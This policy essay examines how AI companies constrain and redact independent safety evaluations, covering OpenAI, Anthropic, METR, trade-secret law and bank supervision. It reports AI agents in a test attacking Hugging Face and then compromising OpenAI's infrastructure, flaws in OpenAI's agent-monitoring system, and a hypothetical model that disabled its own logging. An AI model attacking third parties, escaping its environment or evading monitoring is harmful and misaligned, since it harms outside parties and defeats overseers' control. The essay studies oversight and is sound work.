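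Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings as the work goes on. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Critics complained mostly about access, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff in many cases, choose whom they interview and set different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo themselves describe much the same conditions. Three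 safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the programme. They had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, and the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful around evaluators.

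OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It is true that no standards exist, but Anthropic agreed to better terms with METR a month earlier without them.

### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The incident is now part of a lawsuit by California against OpenAI. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

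The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The parties left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from its last week.

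In Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a detailed appendix shows how the evidence arrived:

| Stage | Records available | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First visit, 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more on request; the full message archive came late on the last day | A draft stating that the authors could not draw confident conclusions |
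| Second visit, 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts | A longer draft warning that most of the relevant activity was probably missing |
| Third visit, 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A published report covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

The researchers had planned only the first visit. Afterward, they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time. During the second visit, the researchers picked out 15 messages related to the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the researchers back to work with a much fuller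 set.

This sequence is the best evidence so far that the right to describe limitations has practical value. The researchers could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could publish a report stating that they had seen a minority of the evidence. OpenAI supplied the rest after they had drafted that warning but before publication. It might have done so anyway, and Wijk and colleagues praise its staff as forthcoming.

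The publication terms favoured OpenAI. The researchers could describe in general the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what is noted in the text.

Most of the removals noted in the text are small. OpenAI withheld some figures and parts of some agents' names as intellectual property. A larger one concerns the agents' written reasoning. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The evaluators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases as such, and left out at least one extract because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. Readers need an agent's exact words to judge whether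 it meant to deceive someone, so this limit reduced what they could check.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI published its own 38-page report at the same time, which covered a longer period in less depth than METR's 91-page report, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, so they could not comment on its account of the incident as OpenAI had on theirs.

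The authors explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and wants them to keep sharing information about incidents voluntarily. They were aware that a harsh experience for one company might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this concern influenced their judgement calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims.

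The authors deserve credit for disclosing this, which few auditors in any industry would do. But readers can't tell from the disclosure which sentences would have been different, and only the authors and OpenAI have the drafts that might show it.

### A 61-page report and its public summary

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood were also reviewing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher. The two researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August with deep access to internal code and documents, under escort and on OpenAI's devices.

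METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

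Much of the long report could reasonably be kept private because it described weaknesses in a security system that an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent could exploit. Some of the delay was also justified because OpenAI needed time to repair the flaws. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

Security does not explain the ban on disclosing redactions. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages about the severity of the flaws" would not help an attacker, and without it readers can't tell whether the summary left out only technical detail or the worst finding. The public summary reports several new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI did not use its rights to suppress all the bad news. But outsiders can't tell how well the summary represents the 61 pages.

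The terms are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Reuters earlier in October that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions. The terms probably date from before the pilot began in July, and METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations. Even so, OpenAI, METR and Redwood were working under a stricter rule for the monitoring review than for the Hugging Face report, though the two projects overlapped.

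| Agreement | What the company may hold back | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Facts in narrow categories | What kind of information is missing, and whether METR objects |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole report, since publication needs approval | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | How removals and refusals limit the conclusions |
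| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Any non-public information | Whether OpenAI removed anything important, in agreed wording where possible |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive facts within it | Nothing independently |

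### Are redactions harmless if the conclusions stay free?

Companies that want to redact reports, and some evaluators who accept redactions, argue that readers mainly need an honest conclusion from someone who saw everything. They think it matters little if the company removes a few supporting facts.

Earlier cases give this argument some support. METR's published report on its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, listed these removals in an online comment and said that none affected the conclusions or the tone. In a review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) made one material edit at the company's request, which did not change the conclusions. The edit concerned a passage about OpenAI's response to one of METR's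 recommendations. The passage had mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI regards such drafts as confidential.

Sato, however, thought company review was reasonable only for a public report that METR did not intend as robust, formal oversight. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI now presents its assessments as part of how it meets the White House Accord. That raises the stakes, because it makes those assessments about as close to formal oversight as frontier AI currently has.

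The argument also assumes that a company's confidential facts and the evidence of risk are mostly separate, but Reuters' sources say they overlap. When they do, the reader must take the evaluator's word for its conclusion. That may be acceptable if the evaluator is trustworthy and can be blunt without consequences, but an evaluator who needs the company's permission to do any further work has a lot to lose.

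Evaluators depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face case. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. METR could study the Chinese models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needs OpenAI to grant access before it can study an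 unreleased OpenAI model.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The footnote in the Hugging Face report is direct evidence for this, because it shows that concern about future access and cooperation can affect a report before the company redacts anything. It doesn't show that the authors changed a finding, and they say they didn't. When an evaluator softens a sentence in advance, there is no removal to disclose, so even the strongest right to object to redactions doesn't help.

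A contract could reduce the pressure by committing the company to several years of access, so that one harsh report doesn't end the relationship, or to sending the full text to someone outside the company who can compare it with the public version. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself. This process prevents a company from controlling the tone and emphasis of the public report, but the company can still withhold facts that would support an unwelcome conclusion.

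AI companies also face some pressure to let evaluators publish freely. A company that has publicly promised independent evaluation needs evaluators whom people believe, and Anthropic went from seeking strict editorial control to giving up its veto over METR in about ten days. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and it got the best terms. SecureBio still needs permission to publish, and Anthropic intends to keep approval rights over the new firms, which have the least reputation to bargain with.

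## Trade secrets and dangerous details as grounds for redaction

A company that redacts part of an audit report usually says either that a rival could profit from the passage or that someone could use it to do harm. Both can be good reasons, but they need different tests, and when a company gives both together, it is hard to check either one.

### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, sets much the same conditions. People in the relevant field must not generally know the information or have easy access to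 it, its secrecy must give it commercial value, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under both tests, information can qualify as a trade secret regardless of how much it matters to others, even if it concerns a catastrophic risk.

Trade secrets can include far more than algorithms and model weights. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), published on the legal website Lawfare, lists training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability could be a trade secret, if the company guards it and rivals would gain from knowing. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that some US courts use in sentencing. Such claims are often not tested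 until they are argued in court, so companies have good reason to treat doubtful secrets as real.

Confidential business information is a broader category than trade secrets. It generally means commercial information that a company keeps private, whether or not the secrecy makes it valuable. Minutes of an awkward board meeting would usually count, even though a competitor could not use them.

Details that are dangerous to publish, such as attack methods, steps towards a biological weapon or unfixed security flaws, are a separate issue from trade secrets. Their commercial value is irrelevant, and publishing them mostly endangers people outside the company. Public benefit can justify a law that overrides a company's financial interest, but it makes little sense as a reason to publish instructions for a weapon.

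One incident can involve trade secrets, confidential business information and dangerous details. In the report on Larkspur's nine unlogged hours, the training method that made the coding model so capable is a trade secret. The email in which a manager told staff to skip a risk review is confidential business information at most. The exact command that switched off the logging is a dangerous detail until engineers fix the flaw. The fact that the model worked unobserved for nine hours should not fall into any of these categories. A resourceful lawyer could still argue that it reveals to rivals how long the model can work alone, and on Hattingh's account of the law that argument is not frivolous.

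### What officials may release

A regulator that holds an unredacted report can't simply publish it. The EU's main rule on this is Article 78 of the AI Act, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of the act's enforcement provisions. It binds the Commission, national regulators, independent assessors and anyone else involved in applying the act. They must treat what they obtain as confidential in a way that protects, in particular:

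- intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code
- the effective application of the act, for example during inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The list includes confidential business information, so a company does not have to show that a document meets the trade secret test. Larkspur's email would probably get some protection.

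Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by a clause of the Trade Secrets Directive, under which courts must reject a trade secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, or who exposed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It also preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings, so a regulator could probably tell the public that a system is dangerous while keeping its design private. But the article does not require a regulator to publish its findings or give it a procedure for weighing secrecy against the public's interest in them. An official risks a lawsuit from the company for publishing too much and faces no comparable risk for publishing too little.

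Confidentiality also affects what regulators can see and keep. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. To get the source code of a high-risk AI system, a market surveillance authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess compliance. It must also have exhausted tests based on other material or found them insufficient. It must delete any collected data it no longer needs. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but it could prevent a later inspector from rechecking a finding with better methods.

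In the United States, anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else. For decades, if a company had been required to submit the information, many courts applied the exemption only when release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

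The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court held, by six votes to three, that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The dissenting justices would still have required some genuine harm from release.

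A frontier developer can meet this test largely by routinely keeping information private, so the exemption covers more of a secretive developer's information. If a federal regulator promised confidentiality and received a full audit report, the report would probably not become public. A 2016 amendment may limit this protection, since it lets agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Lower courts have disagreed on what kind of harm justifies withholding business information.

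### Constitutional limits on forced disclosure

American companies can also challenge a disclosure law itself under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Courts treat trade secrets as property, and publishing a secret destroys most of its value.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), on a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency release pesticide data. Monsanto had submitted some of its data while an earlier version of the law promised secrecy. The Supreme Court held that releasing those data could be a taking because the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that they would stay private. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after Congress changed the law. The Court let the law stand even for the older data because Monsanto could claim compensation.

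A federal appeals court went further in 2002, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Hattingh recounts that the court found Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because of the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients private.

Hattingh concludes from these cases that whenever lawmakers let AI developers redact trade secrets without exception, they strengthen the developers' argument that they expected secrecy all along, which makes a stricter law harder to defend later. He therefore wants states to write a public-interest exception into their first AI laws. Illinois's redaction clause has no such exception and protects trade secrets however much they matter to safety. Even a first law might come too late, because developers have guarded their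 methods for years, and a court that followed the tobacco ruling might find a reasonable expectation of secrecy in that practice alone. States could also reduce the risk by offering compensation, or by making disclosure a condition of a benefit that companies can decline.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these arguments in court. California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling kept the law in force without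 deciding whether it is constitutional.

The case is harder for a state to defend than a lawsuit over audit reports would be, because the training-data law has no explicit exception for trade secrets, while the Illinois law does. A public-interest exception like Hattingh's would make audit reports more useful, but it would also make an audit law more vulnerable to a takings claim.

The compelled-speech claim comes from the First Amendment. Courts usually allow the government to make a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own products if doing so is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. They are stricter when a law demands opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Hattingh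 thinks AI laws can avoid the problem by requiring only factual statements related to safety. That works well for a statement that Larkspur skipped a review on a certain date, but less well for a statement that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, because experts differ on that judgement. The company could at least attribute the judgement to its auditor.

### The case for secrecy

Companies can argue that disclosure helps their rivals, that losing secrets would weaken investment and cooperation, and that the public would gain little. If all three claims are true of a passage, the company should be able to remove it. But a typical audit report mixes such passages with others that do not meet all three conditions.

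Rivals would gain from some disclosures. A description of a failed training method could save a competitor months of computing time, and a novel safety test might be easy to copy once its basic idea is known. Hattingh uses the example of the safety test to show that an honest company might have to redact its whole description of one. But much of what an audit finds has little competitive use. Learning that Larkspur's managers skipped a review or that its alarms failed would not help a rival build a better model. Some disclosures ought to help rivals, such as a warning about a logging fault that they may share.

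The argument about investment is that a company will spend less on research if it has to give away the results. This is plausible for training methods and perhaps for safety tests too, since a developer that must reveal a clever test has less reason to invent one. But developers also test their models because of the law, their customers and fear of a disaster. Pesticide makers have continued to register products in the United States since Congress opened their safety data to disclosure in 1978. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because they could hardly give up the American market, but frontier developers could hardly give it up either. On cooperation, companies do show outsiders more when they can remove things afterwards. How much they would still show under a duty to publish depends on whether the law can compel access.

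The weakest argument for redaction is that the public would gain little from the details. Other researchers, insurers, journalists and legislative staff will read the technical part of an audit report even though most people never will, and ordinary readers benefit when somebody competent can dispute the conclusion. Hattingh adds that nobody can predict which details will matter for safety. A high-level description of a test may look sufficient but leave out how often the test misses the problem, which a specialist would ask about.

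### What METR could not publish about Anthropic

The hardest recent case concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much AI contributes to that improvement. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, so outsiders have an interest in the answer. METR staff examined the question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

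thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive even for METR. METR then submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

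The redactions did not remove METR's conclusions. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It concludes that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR also published one of its main supporting figures. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

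METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had used, and the redactions limited METR's ability to estimate the acceleration of AI development in more detail, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

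The redactions are a serious loss because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders see only METR's latest interpretation and can't judge whether another look at the data would change it. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question. This acknowledgement appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report published by uncutnews.ch.

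According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that the project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, which may be why the redaction right was so much wider than the one Anthropic announced in October.

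The danger argument is serious here. If METR is right that faster progress could bring risky capabilities sooner, then a detailed account of how to achieve it is dangerous in the wrong hands, and perhaps in any hands. But the same account is also very valuable to Anthropic as long as nobody else has it. The company would have wanted to redact it for commercial reasons alone, so the danger argument may not have affected the decision. This is also a problem for Hattingh's exception, which would override trade secrecy but not public safety. A company that lost its commercial ground for a redaction could claim that the passage was dangerous instead.

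Two companion reviews by METR give some idea of what the public record leaves out. Anthropic published a report in August on the risks from its models, and METR later reviewed two sections of it with access to non-public information. METR's *Updates* page dates the review on misalignment in high-stakes settings to 20 October and the one on automated research to 5 November.

METR's best guess in the October review was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

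METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

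In both reviews, the fuller record looked worse for Anthropic than the public one. Two sections of one report are a small sample, and Anthropic did let METR announce the difference, which a company trying to deceive people would not do. Still, someone who had read only the August report would have been too reassured on both subjects. Readers can learn that from METR's reviews, but they still can't work out how far off the public report was.

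### Why redactions should be marked

METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing. An imaginary example shows how much that is worth. Suppose that readers think, before they open an audit report, that there is a 20% chance that the developer has a serious safety gap. Suppose also that developers with a serious gap redact something in 90% of cases, and that developers without one do so in 30% of cases, since they have secrets too. Out of 100 reports, the numbers would be:

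| | Something redacted | Nothing redacted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gap | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No serious gap | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Chance of a serious gap | 18 ÷ 42, about 43% | 2 ÷ 58, about 3% | 20% |

If the law requires companies to mark every redaction, a reader should raise their estimate of the chance of a gap from 20% to about 43% when they see a black bar, and lower it to about 3% when they see a complete report. If companies can remove passages without a trace, all 100 reports look complete, so the estimate should stay at 20%. A trusting reader who assumes that such a report is complete will wrongly put the chance at about 3%.

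Marking redactions benefits careful companies as well as readers. In the example, 56 sound developers publish everything, and they can prove this only if redactions are marked. Marking harms the 24 sound developers with real secrets to protect, because their reports now look suspicious. An evaluator can reduce this harm by stating whether the missing material was important to its conclusions. Suppose it would say "important" for 80% of redacted reports with a serious gap and 10% of those without one. The chance of a gap is then about 86% after "important" and about 14% after "not important", compared with 43% when the evaluator makes no such statement.

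In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR told readers that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. In a November report, it told them that most of its best evidence had been removed. Readers have more reason to trust the reasoning in the *Frontier Risk Report*, even if the same people wrote both.

The calculation depends on companies redacting selectively. If developers without a gap also redacted something in 90% of cases, seeing a redaction would leave the chance of a gap at 20%. Companies that redact by habit therefore make every company's redactions less informative.

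A company can also avoid the bar by leaving the information out of its report. This matters most when an outside evaluator reviews a document that the company wrote. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. It also used material from outside the report, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A rule requiring companies to mark redactions would have alerted readers to the five passages but not to the other material. To cover such omissions, a law has to specify what the report must contain.

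### Remedies for over-redaction

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce excessive redaction, and each works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full text to the regulator | An official can see the hidden evidence | The public still can't, and the official may never look |
| Written reasons for each redaction | Readers can see which ground the company claims | Vague reasons, if nobody tests them |
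| A neutral reviewer with power to overrule | Doubtful claims | Cost, delay and the need for expertise |
| Delayed release | Secrets that lose their value and flaws that engineers fix | Details that stay dangerous, and decisions made in the meantime |

Sending the full text to a regulator would have made a large difference in the Anthropic case. No law required the company to give anyone in government METR's 100 pages. A government can read an account of what speeds up AI research without competing with Anthropic, though people who want to steal it would target the government's computers. thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could produce the report, but it requires more of politicians than a rule that delivers the text automatically, because they have to take an interest at the right moment.

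Written reasons for redactions take little effort to provide, and they would be more useful if the company had to give a separate reason for each passage and say whether it was claiming a trade secret or a danger. "Confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" covers both. If Anthropic had labelled some redactions as purely commercial, readers could have asked why a company's revenue should outweigh the public's need to understand the risk. This approach has limits, since METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In September 2025, Hattingh noted that draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois all required a justification but had no specific rules on what would count as a sufficient one.

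A neutral reviewer can test the reasons given for redactions. The best evidence that this works comes from a lawsuit rather than an audit. In a copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic, both sides asked the court to keep large parts of their filings secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) says that early in the case "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides". The judge denied every pending motion to seal. The parties then persuaded him to let them try again with only essential redactions, and they turned out to need much less secrecy than they had first requested.

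The court also set a useful default by denying any redaction it did not expressly approve. In Illinois, a developer's redaction stands unless somebody successfully challenges it. The case is little evidence about AI companies in particular, because it involved court files rather than safety reports and both the authors and Anthropic asked to redact too much. It does suggest that people who choose their own redactions ask for too much until somebody refuses.

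Hattingh proposes a review procedure that a state could adopt. The developer submits its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who checks them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest another way to convey the information. The developer then publishes the corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already make companies defend their secrecy claims similarly, and let members of the public petition to have those claims challenged. The legal standard would include Hattingh's exception, under which a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them.

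Hattingh doubts that a private auditor picked by the developer would have the interest or expertise to rule on trade secrets, and an attorney general's office may know the law but not the technology. A technical evaluator can do part of the job. METR did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), but it could only comment on the redactions. An independent public body with technical staff and the power to order publication would be better suited to the job, and Hattingh mentions an administrative body as one option.

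Delayed publication works for secrets that become less sensitive over time. A security gap is usually safe to describe once engineers have closed it, and a training method loses commercial value as rivals catch up. If AI progress has doubled in speed, such secrets should lose their value sooner, and lawmakers could set shorter delays. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous, so a company should be able to redact them permanently. Delaying evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating by a year might protect both Anthropic's lead and everyone else's safety, but governments would by then have made the decisions that the evidence should have informed. A law could require that the conclusions be published immediately, that the regulator receive the full evidence the same day, and that each commercial redaction expire on a set date unless the company can justify it again.

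## Keeping findings confidential so that companies cooperate

When findings are published by default, redaction rules determine which parts the public sees. Supervisors in several other industries instead keep most findings private by default, because they expect companies to cooperate better that way.

### The case for private findings

People tell an inspector more when the inspector can't publish what they say. A Larkspur engineer who suspects that the model switched off its own logs might say so in a private conversation. If the remark could appear in a public report, and later in a lawsuit, Larkspur's lawyers would tell the engineer to answer only the question asked. An inspector with legal powers can demand documents but can't force people to share their suspicions, which often show which documents to demand.

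Private findings can also reach the company sooner. An inspector can report a flaw the day they find it and ask the company to fix it. A public finding has to withstand challenges from the company's lawyers, so the inspector gathers more evidence and argues over wording while the flaw remains unfixed.

Publishing findings can itself cause harm, most obviously in banking. Depositors who read that examiners have doubts about a bank may withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals will ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Readers can also misunderstand findings. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection results are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so a 20% deficiency rate among a firm's inspected audits does not mean that 20% of all its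 audits are deficient. Similarly, the AI developer that gives auditors the most access may have the most published faults.

The argument that publishing findings causes panic is the least relevant to AI. Customers who leave a developer after a bad report reduce its revenue, but they don't make its models fail. The argument that publication makes staff less candid matters more, because evaluators without legal powers depend on what staff choose to tell them. But a supervisor can protect the people who speak and still publish its conclusions. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near-misses, removed the names and published the lessons. An AI regulator could likewise keep an engineer's remark private while reporting that a developer's logs failed for nine hours.

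### What Brundage and colleagues would publish

Brundage and colleagues argue instead that publishing more would not by itself let outsiders verify safety claims, because much of the evidence is legitimately secret and most readers couldn't interpret it anyway. They expect the gap between public and private information to widen. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, and may publish less about safeguards as criminals learn to exploit the details. Systems will also become more complex, and models may produce deliberately deceptive outputs, so testing the public product will reveal less.

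One proposal would let auditors see the secret evidence and tell everyone else how much confidence the audit supports. Its four AI Assurance Levels are meant to convey that confidence. They differ in cost, which is only roughly estimated, and in what auditors could miss.

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment |
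| 2 | $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; problems outside the sample |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

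Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. The statement "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" is therefore much weaker there than at the third level, where an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit.

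The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a standardised summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write a summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about redaction.

That could be less than the Illinois act requires, since a summary can leave out the auditor's reasoning. The attestation would at least stop a company from calling a serious failure minor. But readers would have to trust the auditor, so the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms.

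### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision, which Anthropic has used as a comparison for its embedded evaluators, is the best-known example of confidential oversight. Under federal rules, examination reports and ratings belong to the supervisor, and a bank may not reveal them without permission. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts them from disclosure. Formal enforcement orders are normally public, so outsiders usually learn of a problem only when supervisors issue one.

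Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses well before it failed.

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how the bank manages liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand | No |
| May 2022 | Three more findings cover the board, risk management and internal audit | No |
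| Summer 2022 | Supervisors rate the bank's governance and controls as deficient | No |
| November 2022 | A further finding covers the bank's exposure to rising interest rates | No |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital | Yes |
| 9–10 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw about $42 billion in a day, and regulators close the bank | Yes |

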